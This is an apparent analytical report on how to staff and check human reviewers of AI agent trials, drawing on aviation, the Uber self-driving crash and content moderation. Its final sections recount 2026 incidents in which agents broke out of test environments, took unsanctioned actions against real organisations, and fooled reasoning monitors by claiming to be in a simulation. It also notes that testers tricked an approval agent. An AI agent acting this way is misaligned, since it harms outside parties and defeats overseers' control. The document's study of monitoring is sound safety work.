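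Trial organisers can tell more easily than a cockpit observer whether a reviewer missed a problem or noticed it and stayed silent. They could ask reviewers to write down every doubt privately before any discussion, then compare those notes with the problems the reviewers raised. Dismukes and Berman's advice to airlines would also help. They suggest specifying when to challenge and having the monitoring pilot name the error, as in "20 knots fast", since a first officer may find it easier to state a specific fact than a general objection. A reviewer could likewise say "it used an administrator password at step 140".

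Pairs also seem to improve with practice. Crews flying together for the first time made 22.4 deviations per flight, compared with 14.2 for other crews, although only eight flights were first flights and the overall difference was not clearly significant. Crews made 18.6 deviations per flight on their first day together and 13.9 on later days, a significant difference. A four-week trial should probably keep the same pairs together for at least several days, but they will learn which of them is reliable, and in the laboratory that encouraged people to check less.

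Dismukes and Berman feared that CRM training had become a formality at airlines short of money. They also cited a 1994 study by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of major airline accidents over 12 years that the board attributed to crew error. Poor monitoring or failure to challenge errors played a part in 84% of them. The study covered only flights that crashed, so the figure doesn't measure how often a second pilot prevented a crash.

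### Flying with one pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps, which would reduce the number of pilots needed on long flights. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, calls this extended minimum-crew operations. A more ambitious proposal would use a single pilot for the whole flight.

The idea has some precedent, since pilots already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes under EASA's guidance. The new arrangement would leave one pilot alone for two to two and a half hours. Supporters argue that modern cockpits are automated enough to make up for the second pilot's absence.

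Rutten, Zon and Roelen examined that claim for EASA in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025) and concluded that in some situations nobody could show that the arrangement was as safe as two pilots. They found no procedure or technology that could fully replace cross-checking by a colleague. Existing sensors were also worse than a colleague at noticing that a pilot had fallen ill, especially if the illness was partial or subtle. A pilot woken in an emergency might not think clearly for up to 35 minutes.

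*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes an experiment in which nine crews flew an Airbus A350 simulator through two emergencies, a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. One pilot in each crew left the cockpit beforehand and, once called back, was not supposed to help for 15 minutes, to represent the time needed to wake up fully.

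All nine lone pilots carried out the steps for the hydraulic failure correctly. But one accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because of a warning, and three rated their mental workload at 8 or more out of 10. Another pilot chose to divert to a closed airport. The returning colleague didn't catch the mistake, but the pilot realised it while explaining the decision to them.

The returning pilot broke the 15-minute rule in five of the nine crews during the medical emergency and in six during the hydraulic failure. First officers also worried about waking a captain without a good enough reason. The experiment suggests possible hazards, but it can't show how much riskier one pilot would be, because it had only nine crews and none of them flew the same emergencies with both pilots present throughout.

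EASA has paused its work on single-pilot flights. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it recommends going ahead. According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, that technology includes cockpit systems that can manage workload and monitor the pilot's health. Flyer's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks single-pilot airliners have stalled for the time being. The assessment for EASA deserves more weight than the campaigns of pilots' unions and manufacturers, because the unions have jobs to protect and the manufacturers have aircraft to sell.

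Agent trials could use a similar arrangement, with one reviewer watching and a colleague on call. It should work better than in an aircraft, because the reviewer can pause the agent while the colleague catches up. But reviewers would still be reluctant to call a senior colleague at night, as the pilots were to wake a captain. The pilots asked for clear rules on when to do so, and reviewers would need them too.

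In September 2026 the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended exemptions that had let a single pilot fly older Cessna Citation jets designed for two. Ryan (2026), in *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions*, reports that these jets had about twice as many accidents per aircraft as other Citations. But the other Citations also had only one pilot, so the figures don't compare one pilot with two. The FAA also counted aircraft instead of hours flown, and trade groups have asked to see its data.

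The reasons for the decision are more useful for agent trials than the accident rate. Pilots could fly alone only if they had extra training and checks, but the FAA found incomplete records, improper training and falsified checks. Of the 14 exemption holders it reviewed, 13 lost their exemptions or failed to get them extended. A company that lets one reviewer work alone because of special training should make sure the training happens.

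### The test car in Tempe

Testing a self-driving car on public roads resembles an agent trial more than flying an airliner does, because an unfinished system does a real task while an employee watches and takes over if it goes wrong. On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The fullest account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

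The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Its classification changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It determined that a crash was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm, and to rely on the operator to respond to the emergency.

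The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it, and looked down again about 6 seconds before the impact. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

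Fatigue was not a factor, according to the NTSB. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, so even the 20-minute limit at some airports would not have relieved the operator in time. She had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The NTSB called her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

According to Fortune (2019), Uber cut its operators from two per car to one less than five months before the crash, while Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, still used two. The NTSB accepted that a tablet Uber had installed made monitoring simpler, but found that removing the second operator gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard.

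Uber banned operators from using phones, and each car had a camera facing the driver. But managers checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible offence. Uber encouraged operators to report one another, but it was hard for them to spot offences when each was alone in a car. Between April 2017 and February 2018, managers found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Nobody had reported or disciplined the operator in the crash, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her videos.

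Supervisors could have monitored operators with little effort by sampling the videos. Someone who checked ten random moments from this trip would have had about a 98% chance of seeing the operator looking down at least once. One glance down would prove nothing, because operators had to use the tablet, but several would be a good reason to watch the whole recording. People running an agent trial can sample their reviewers' work in the same way, for example by checking which parts of a transcript the reviewers opened.

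Uber restarted testing in December 2018 with two operators in each car and a system that monitored their attention in real time. It also kept the manufacturer's emergency braking switched on and stopped its own software from delaying hard braking. The NTSB said the second operator and the attention monitoring began to address failures in supervision.

### Would a second operator have prevented it?

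A second operator may well have helped, since they could have watched the road, seen the phone and objected. Even one who looked away just as often might have helped. If each operator looks away a third of the time, independently of the other, nobody is watching for about 11% of the trip. With high dependence between them, the figure is about 22%. Neither figure allows for the possibility that each operator watches less because the other is there.

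But the crash can't show how much a second operator reduces risk, because it was a single event and several other safeguards were also missing. Uber had disabled the manufacturer's emergency braking while its own system was driving. In the manufacturer's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles per hour in the other three. The emergency braking might therefore have saved her even with one operator or none.

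The 18 phone offences are also inconclusive because they cover periods with both one and two operators. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment, supervision and protection against complacency as contributing factors. It included the removal of the second operator in its findings but not in its formal statement of the cause.

The Uber case is better evidence against relying on an unsupervised person as the last safeguard. For agents, the equivalent of emergency braking is software that blocks a dangerous action until someone approves it. Developers who disable such controls during a trial to prevent false alarms make the reviewer the only safeguard, as Uber did with its operator.

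Other companies have since tested and run robotaxis with fewer people in the car. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, one employee rode in the front passenger seat. By then Waymo was carrying passengers in several American cities with no employee in the car, though it usually began testing in a new city with a specialist at the wheel. Waymo's remote staff answer questions that the cars send in unclear situations. This lets a small team support many cars, but it depends on the car detecting when it needs help, and an AI agent that misinterprets its permissions may never request help.

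## Records and surveys from content moderation

Content moderators decide whether posts break a platform's rules. Large social media companies recheck samples of their moderators' work, whereas Uber filmed its test operators but seldom watched the recordings. European law also requires these social media companies to publish figures on their moderation. Moderation resembles transcript review in a way that reading mammograms and screening baggage do not, because two careful people can look at the same words and disagree about whether there is a problem.

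### From an automated flag to an appeal

On Facebook, software checks posts first. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) counts 23.8 million removals of posts and other user content in the European Union in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automated. The automated share was 99% for spam but only 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement, where meaning depends more on context.

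People review the posts that software can't settle, starting with the most serious, the fastest-spreading and the most likely to break a rule. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer judges a queue of posts individually. Harder cases go to reviewers with the right language or subject knowledge, who can pass them on to policy specialists. A single reviewer therefore usually judges each post, with someone to consult if needed.

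Most of these reviewers have little discretion. *CoPE* (2025), which presents a language model for labelling content, explains that platforms give frontline staff black-and-white rules so that different people reach the same answer. Specialists can weigh unusual cases but are too slow to handle more than a tiny fraction of decisions.

Some removed posts are supposed to get a second review, but whether they do depends on who is free. CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, describes a case in which Meta removed a post and queued it for rechecking, but nobody read it. Meta blamed how much review capacity it had allocated to that market and the higher priority its software gave to other posts. Its Urdu reviewers were also shared among several kinds of work. Organisers of an agent trial who promise a second reading "where needed" could easily fail to provide it in a busy week unless they set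 aside hours for it.

A user who disagrees with a decision can complain to the platform, which reviews the decision again. The user can then go to an independent dispute body. Separately, Meta's staff audit random samples of decisions made by both software and people.

*BAN-PL* (2023) presents a dataset built from posts removed by moderators at the Polish site Wykop and describes how they review reports. Five moderators independently judge every reported post, and the majority decides. Appeals go only to moderators who had no part in the first decision. An agent trial could copy the appeal rule with almost no extra effort by having someone who was not involved in a finding hear the developers' objections to it.

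### Mistaken removals

In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and make fewer mistakes. It estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong, and said it now more often had several reviewers reach a decision before removing content. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) repeats the estimate, which excluded large spam attacks, and reports that mistakes in the United States had since fallen by about half. By the end of June 2026, about 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

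It is unclear whether the extra reviewers reduced mistaken removals, because Meta also relaxed some rules and began waiting for users to report less serious violations instead of searching for them. A platform that removes less content will usually make fewer mistaken removals. SMEX, a digital rights group, doubts that the early figures reflect what was happening on the platforms, because the changes affected how Meta assessed and counted violations such as hate speech.

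Requiring all reviewers to agree before a removal also lets more violations through, just as two transcript reviewers catch fewer problems under that rule than one does alone. Meta could reasonably accept this to avoid silencing people by mistake. An agent trial has less reason to accept it, because a false alarm there takes up some staff time but doesn't silence anyone.

### What a reversed decision measures

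The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to publish how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. Maynard compiled the figures for July to December 2025 in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. Platforms that disclosed outcomes at least partly reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million decisions that users had challenged.

| Platform | Complaints, July to December 2025 | Share reversed |
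|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Snapchat | 0.13 million | 11.8% |

These reversal rates cover only decisions that users complained about, so they aren't error rates for all decisions. TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, while *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) gives its total for the same period as 259 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms. If the complaints all concerned those actions, TikTok reversed just under 3% of them. The reversal figures are then consistent with a true error rate anywhere from about 3%, if everyone who didn't complain was treated correctly, to 46%, if they were wronged as often as those who did.

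A reversal doesn't always mean that the first reviewer was wrong. Snap, which owns Snapchat, counts a decision as overturned even if it was correct at the time and the policy has changed since. The mistake can also be the second reviewer's. Meta warns that some restored posts had not been removed by mistake, and that some posts removed by mistake are never restored.

Independent bodies reverse a larger share of the decisions they review, but they see an even more selective group of cases. Maynard counted about 15,000 disputes brought to these bodies, roughly one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. Of the disputes that reached a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. One body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with the platform in 59% of cases where it could review the content.

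Combining different kinds of decision in one rate can also hide large differences between them. Meta reports that it later restored 4.1% of what its automated systems acted on across Facebook and Instagram. For ordinary content on Facebook, however, the rate was higher in all 24 official EU languages, from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall figure probably includes automated account closures. There were more than 100 million of these on Facebook alone, and users got back fewer than 1% of all closed accounts after a complaint. An agent's failure rate could look similarly low if most of its runs were easy, so it makes sense to report the rate for each type of task.

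In an agent trial, developers are the people most likely to appeal, and they will appeal against flags. Nobody has a reason to appeal when a reviewer wrongly passes a run. The number of successful appeals would therefore give the organisers some evidence about false alarms but none about missed problems.

### Violations that stay up

On social media, people do complain about what reviewers leave up. Facebook received 1.9 million such complaints about ordinary content in the EU in the first half of 2025 and removed something in 9.8% of them. When users complained about a removal, Facebook restored the content about 35% of the time. The lower rate for content left up doesn't show that Facebook misses fewer violations than it wrongly removes posts, because many people report posts that they dislike but that break no rule. In a more selective set of 1,400 disputes about reported hate speech that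 platforms had left up, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of the decisions, according to Euronews (2026).

The most useful figure would be the detection rate, which platforms call recall. Trujillo and colleagues list the rates platforms reported for their automated systems. Facebook's had an accuracy of 100%, after rounding, but a recall of 52%. Accuracy can be so much higher because it also counts the harmless posts that the software correctly leaves alone. A reviewer in the invented trial who passed every run without reading it would be 99% accurate and catch none of the ten serious actions.

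YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements. The first number is so low that it may be a reporting error. Trujillo and colleagues found many oddities in the data, including a report from X, formerly Twitter, that listed more moderators proficient in English than moderators in total.

Meta also estimates how common violations are by having people label samples of content. In late 2025 its estimate for nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent rise to better training for reviewers and changes in how they worked, which altered their labelling. An agent could seem to get worse during a trial for the same reason. Organisers who retrain reviewers partway through can't compare results from before and after unless the reviewers reread some of the earlier transcripts.

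### When moderators disagree about the rule

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes two audits in which pairs of volunteer Reddit moderators judged the same comments. The pairs disagreed on 13% of 134 comments in one audit and 23% of 222 in the other. The audit judgments differed from the original moderation outcomes at rates of 26% and 28%.

Some of those disagreements were probably oversights, but a comment is short, and both moderators had presumably read it. In a long transcript, one reviewer may never have noticed the line that troubles the other. Organisers can usually find out by showing the first reviewer the line. If the reviewer missed it, a second reader can help catch such problems. If the reviewer saw it and thought the task allowed it, the disagreement is about judgment and needs a different remedy.

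When reviewers disagree about what a rule means, adding a reviewer changes the rule in practice without anyone deciding to change it. For example, one reviewer may think that permission to "contact suppliers" covers sending them a price list, while another doesn't. If either reviewer can flag a run, the trial adopts the stricter reading, and if both must agree, it adopts the looser one. A third reviewer only adds another opinion. Someone with authority over the agent's permissions has to decide what the rule means, and reviewers then have to apply that decision to the runs they have already read.

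Written rules help reviewers agree, but much disagreement remains. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) had Arab users judge Arabic posts that Facebook had censored, once by Facebook's written rules and once by their own opinion. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.52 with the rules and 0.37 without them. These users weren't trained moderators, but Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* acknowledges that two professional reviewers can also reach different decisions when a policy isn't specific enough.

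Percentage agreement is misleading when problems are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), people who labelled tweets agreed more than 97% of the time on whether a tweet was a scam, but the average kappa across languages was only 0.25. If two reviewers each flagged 10 of the invented trial's 1,000 runs at random, they would still agree on 98% of the 1,000. The share of one reviewer's flags that the other also made is more informative.

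In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities, mostly political or controversial ones. About one in seven actions belonged to a disputed case, where different moderators took contradictory actions. In 87% of the disputes, the first moderator was a bot and the last was a person, who usually restored what the bot had removed. (The paper also states that 54% of disputed cases involved only people, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%.) The one-in-seven figure is therefore better evidence that bots remove too much than that people often disagree. The logs also can't show whether moderators would have disagreed about a comment that only one person looked at.

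Moderators who reversed another moderator's decision had served an average of 51 days longer than the person they reversed. Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting beginners. Newer moderators could equally be reluctant to overrule longer-serving ones, much as first officers hesitate to correct captains.

Koshy and colleagues built software that predicts which comments moderators will disagree about and recommends those for a panel. Panel members can't see others' votes until they vote themselves. In a simulation with a large public dataset, sending a third of the comments to panels made decisions almost as consistent as sending all of them. With a real rule from one Reddit community, similar consistency required sending 60%. If the same proportions applied to the invented trial, second readings would take 83 or 150 hours instead of 250. The simulation measured only consistency,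 though, and a panel can be consistently wrong. The method also needs a record of how each reviewer has judged earlier cases, which a new four-week trial won't have.

### Volume, targets and distressing material

Platforms outsource much of this work. In January 2022 Meta said its partner companies employed more than 15,000 reviewers at over 20 sites. Outsourcing makes it easier to cover many languages and time zones. In an agent trial, though, a contractor's reviewer may know little about what the customer meant to permit, and may have nobody to ask when a decision is needed.

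Software is replacing some moderators. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the EU in its latest disclosure, down from 6,354 in October 2024, and that it automated 94.1% of about 104 million removals in the first half of 2026. The remaining moderators probably have harder work, though not necessarily more of it. Meta plans the same shift, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), with language models taking over the easier work while people concentrate on the most sensitive and difficult cases. A daily target for decisions becomes harder to meet when the easy ones are automated.

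In response to a newspaper story, Facebook (2018) said its reviewers focused on "accuracy, not quotas". But a company can set a pace without a quota by how many people it hires. At Wykop, 14 moderators dealt with 30,000 to 60,000 reported items a month. With five judgments on each item, each moderator would make roughly 11,000 to 21,000 judgments a month. If they all worked full time and did nothing else, they would have 28 to 56 seconds for each one. One moderator per item would have allowed two to five minutes. Nobody seems to have tested whether five hurried judgments are better than one slower one, but every trial with a fixed budget involves that choice. If five people read every run in the invented trial's 250 hours, they would have three minutes per transcript.

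If runs turn out longer than expected, the organisers can leave enough time to read each one by reviewing fewer of them and recording how many went unread. Rushing through the planned number is worse, because the records will still show every run as reviewed.

The best-known harm to moderators comes from looking at violence and abuse. Meta offers its reviewers counselling and a 24-hour support line, and its software lets them blur images, mute videos or view material in black and white. Meta reports no results for these measures. Most people reviewing agents will see emails, spreadsheets and code, so they need such measures much less. The exceptions are reviewers in trials of agents that handle abusive content, or in tests of whether an agent will help with something horrible.

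Volume and criticism are a separate source of strain, which agent reviewers share. Alipour and colleagues cite research in which many volunteer moderators burned out or left, and describe volunteers as facing high expectations, little support and frequent challenges to their decisions. Volunteers have no employer's quota, so quotas can't fully explain this strain. The rate of burnout is hard to judge from surveys of this kind of workforce, because people who have already quit are the least likely to answer. As launch approaches, a reviewer in an agent trial may face similar pressure from a growing queue and developers who dispute every flag.

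None of the platforms' figures quoted here are broken down by hour of the shift, so they cannot be used to decide how long a reviewer should work. The screening and laboratory studies are a better guide for that.

### Checking the people who check

Meta's *Why Claims of Bias in Our Content Review Process Are Wrong* (2023) describes two precautions. Software assigns posts to reviewers at random, so they can't choose what they judge, and auditors recheck a random sample from every review team each week. According to Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019), outside advisers found the company's auditing well designed, provided the company carried it out as described. That condition matters because Uber's written rules for its operators would also have looked adequate.

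Random allocation is worth copying in an agent trial because it stops reviewers from picking the short transcripts and makes their results easier to compare. With four reviewers reading 250 runs apiece, each would raise about 12 false alarms, enough to notice someone who raises three times as many as the rest. But each would have only two or three serious actions to find, far too few to show who is good at finding them.

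Rereading passed runs doesn't solve that problem. In the invented trial, a single reader who catches 7 of the 10 serious actions and raises 50 false alarms passes 943 runs, 3 of them bad. An auditor with the same 70% detection rate who rereads 100 of those runs at random has about a one in five chance of finding any of the 3 bad ones. That rereading takes 25 hours, and measuring detection with planted failures takes much less work. Audits are better for finding out whether a reviewer skips the tool calls or has misunderstood a rule, since either problem is likely to show up in many runs.

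Auditors make mistakes as well. Meta's *Precision* explains how the company estimates the share of its removals that were correct. Meta has people relabel a sample, sometimes with two people per item and a third to break ties, and acknowledges that they sometimes get the label wrong.

This creates an awkward incentive if the company also scores its reviewers by how often the auditor agrees with them. Reviewers would score best by applying the rule when it is clear and guessing what the auditor will say when it isn't. Scores could then rise without anyone judging better, and reviewers who had all learned to imitate the same auditor would miss the same things, so a second reader would add little.

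The choice of score also affects what reviewers flag. Meta measures precision, the share of removals that were right. The reader in the invented trial makes 57 flags, of which 7 are right, for a precision of 12%, compared with Meta's 91% on Facebook. The reader is still doing useful work, because serious actions are rare and a false alarm takes only half an hour to clear. Someone under pressure to raise a 12% score would stop flagging anything doubtful.

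Dropping individual scores would be a mistake, since people working with a partner in the laboratory kept up their effort when they expected feedback on their own work. A sensible compromise is to score reviewers only on planted failures, where the right answer is known, and not on disputed cases. In disputed cases, an auditor's disagreement with a reviewer can be a sign that the rule needs rewriting. Meta says it uses its audits partly to find gaps in its policies.

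Timing also affects what an audit can find. In late 2025, a software bug more than doubled Meta's mistaken removals for what the company calls a very brief period. An update to an agent or its monitor could cause a similar short rise in errors during a trial, and an auditor who samples only on Mondays could miss it. Meta also tests new automated tools by having them record what they would have done, without acting, while people check the results. Trial organisers could test an automated monitor in the same way before letting it decide which transcripts to leave out of human review.

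## What AI labs and evaluators report from their own agent trials

AI companies use software to check nearly everything their own agents do, and people review part of what it flags. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes the usual arrangement, in which separate AI models called monitors read transcripts of the agents' work and flag anything suspicious. Human reviewers then decide whether the flagged activity is a real concern and choose a response.

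Most published figures concern agents that a company's own staff use for research and engineering. Companies often use their strongest models this way before releasing them, so this internal use resembles a pre-deployment trial, except that it has no fixed end and the company depends on the agents' work.

### Fifty transcripts a week

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report by Apollo Research, which tests AI models. If one person could watch eight agents, the theoretical maximum in the invented trial, watching them all live would take 3,750 people on duty at a time, and a total staff of about 18,000 to cover every hour of the week.

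Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, where monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Other software filters and summarises the flags, and people read about 50 of the transcripts. Apollo inferred from OpenAI's voluntary reports that between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the company's internal coding runs went to a person for review.

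Reading 50 transcripts at 15 minutes each takes 12.5 hours, about a third of one person's working week. Reading all 100,000 would take 25,000 hours, a week's work for about 700 people. So the software that cuts 100,000 flags to 50 probably matters more than how the review of those 50 is staffed. In the invented trial, the automated monitor sends the reviewer 8 of the 10 serious actions, and the reviewer catches 5.6. If a second filter kept only 80% of the serious actions the monitor flagged, the same reviewer would catch about 4.5.

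*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that Anthropic has not extensively tested how well its summarising software and its reviewers work, and that OpenAI has not yet set standards for how reliable its reviewers should be. Apollo has tested both companies' automated reviewers by planting failures in real transcripts, but it knows of no published test of the people who review the flags. Neither company appears to have disclosed how many reviewers it has, how long they work at a stretch, whether two people ever read the same transcript, or what share of real problems they catch. The labs' method is closest to auditing a sample chosen by risk, but their figures aren't enough to tell whether having reviewers work in pairs or shifts would improve it.

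Anthropic reports that people almost always review a transcript within a week, and within a few days early in a model's internal use. That is soon enough to fix a recurring fault before release but not to stop a run. If one incident raised 5,000 flags, clearing them at 50 transcripts a week would take nearly two years. A company would presumably move faster in a crisis, as Apollo accepts, but it would need people who already knew how to do the work.

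### Letting software approve

Apollo cites a statement by Anthropic that about 80% of the time in sessions with its model Claude is spent waiting for human input. Faster approval of the agent's actions would shorten sessions by less than 80%, because some of the waiting is probably for new instructions.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI has handed most approvals in its coding agent, Codex, to a second AI. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs permission for anything outside it, such as connecting to a network. With Auto-review, a separate agent grants or refuses permission, taking into account what the user asked for and how much harm the action could do.

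In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 needed permission. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, in line with OpenAI's general figure of about 200 times fewer interruptions.

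OpenAI made the change partly because human approval was working badly. Some users approved commands they didn't understand, because of fatigue or lack of expertise. Others avoided the requests by switching off the limits, and a sizable minority inside the company had set Codex to run any command beginning with "python" without approval. This supports the warning that constant requests wear people down, but it doesn't show how many harmful actions users approved.

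Auto-review denied 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible. It denied 99.3% of another set, in which malicious text had misled the agent, but 90.2% when the tests included destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues say most of the extra misses were cases Auto-review rated too minor to block, and researchers often agreed.

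These rates are far above the 45% to 54% that people achieved in the studies of agent review, but those people were looking for different errors in different material. A fair comparison would give the same dangerous actions to users and to Auto-review. OpenAI compared the two on ordinary work, where Auto-review approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% could be false alarms by Auto-review or mistakes that the users let through.

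A more serious limitation is that Auto-review reviews only requests to leave the sandbox, so it never examined 9,280 of the 10,000 actions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make its requests look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Their testers also misled Auto-review into approving some commands. Its practice of ending a run after repeated denials is worth copying, because it prevents an agent from resubmitting a refused request until it gets approval.

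Each of the three requests that reach the user is more likely to be a real problem than each of the original 720, so the tendency to miss rare problems should be weaker. But someone who gets three requests in 10,000 actions gets little practice and may assume that no request means no problem. An agent trial could use something like Auto-review for routine permissions while a person still approves every payment and deletion.

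### Stopping the run before calling someone

Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and added new monitoring after its models reached real computer systems in several such tests. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier that checks a model's actions in real time for attempts to break out of the test environment and for unexpected internet access. If the classifier detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

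Having the classifier end the run removes the main weakness of live monitoring, because the agent can do no more damage even if the reviewer takes ten minutes to respond. The reviewer can also be on call instead of watching a screen, which makes the vigilance decrement less important. But a false alarm may end a run that has taken hours, and staff with a deadline may then want to loosen the classifier, much as Uber delayed its car's emergency braking in case of a false alarm.

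Anthropic has also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the agent should have no internet access, and testers should verify this before each evaluation. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for forbidden routes when it isn't. Every prompt should state what the agent may and may not do. An automated monitor given these limits should end any run in which the agent breaks them and alert a person.

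Before any of this, testers have the agent try to escape from the test environment, without internet access and under close human supervision. This is a sensible use of expensive reviewers, because they can closely watch a limited number of risky runs rather than thousands. However, it can only reveal problems that appear under those conditions. The practices set no minimum number of reviewers, limit on their hours or deadline for responding to an alert.

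In a later assessment, Anthropic tested several monitors on transcripts of three of its incidents. The new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but this was the easiest kind of test for them because cases like these had prompted their design. Other monitors, which read the agent's written reasoning after a run, missed the incident that worried the company most. The agent had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, which led them to treat its actions as harmless.

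A human second reader who reads the agent's explanation first could make the same mistake. Anthropic's staff did something similar in July 2026, when they described the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it could see was simulated. After a longer investigation, they concluded that Claude had discounted considerable evidence that the internet was real, and that they should not have based such strong claims on Claude's statements.

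### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Published incidents are a selected sample. They leave out incidents that nobody noticed or that a company noticed but did not disclose, and most accounts come from the organisations responsible. Many of the incidents also happened in cybersecurity tests with the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. We therefore can't use them to calculate how often agents misbehave or what share of problems reviewers catch, but they give examples of how long discovery and response can take.

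The table draws on AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's assessment, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* and the dates Dubach gives in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

| Incident | What exposed or ended it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|
| AISI cybersecurity test, July 2026 | General network monitoring raised an alarm | Up to 3 days to the alarm, then within an hour to stop all runs |
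| OpenAI agents inside the systems of Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face cut off access | About 4.5 days from the first known action |
| A separate OpenAI run | An automated monitor flagged it | 15 minutes to the flag, 3 more until a person began reviewing, then 2.5 hours to stop the run |
| Three Anthropic incidents | A search of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Found after the runs had ended |
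| A fourth Anthropic incident, January 2026 | Staff were gathering transcripts for METR | About 7 months |

In the separate OpenAI run, nearly 90% of the delay came after a person had started the review. A second reviewer on standby could have started it at most three minutes sooner. Someone with the authority to pause the run immediately might have saved most of the 2.5 hours, unless that time was spent deciding whether the flag was serious. Even then, the run could have stayed paused until the decision was made.

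The incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, involved 17,613 recorded actions over four and a half days. That is one every 22 seconds on average, too fast for anyone to have judged each one before it ran. OpenAI says its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If so, the failure was mainly in where OpenAI used its monitoring, and more reviewers would not have helped unless the activity reached them. But OpenAI was judging its own software in hindsight, which doesn't prove that the guardrails would have worked at the time.

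### Ten bad runs in 122

AISI's case gives the best figures for comparing ways of reviewing runs. The institute ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access and turning off the developers' filters. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The actions began on 25 July, but AISI found out only on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system.

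The response was much faster than the detection. The evaluation team began examining the agent's activity within minutes, and AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Over the following hours and days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. AISI acknowledges that monitoring designed for the evaluation could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now introducing such monitoring.

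If AISI had instead relied on an auditor reading a random sample of 12 runs, the sample would have included at least one of the ten bad runs about 66% of the time. An auditor who catches 70% of problems would have found at least one about 52% of the time. Any particular run, including the one that raised the alarm, would have had only about a 10% chance of being in the sample. An audit after the evaluation would also have come too late to prevent anything.

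Choosing runs by model would have worked much better. Nine of the ten bad runs used Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that accounted for 43 of the 122 runs. Twelve runs drawn at random from those 43 would have included a bad one about 96% of the time. AISI could not have known this beforehand, but an auditor might reasonably have read a few runs from each model first, then more from any model that caused concern. Clinical monitors in the ADAMON study similarly checked a few patients at each hospital before deciding where to check more closely.

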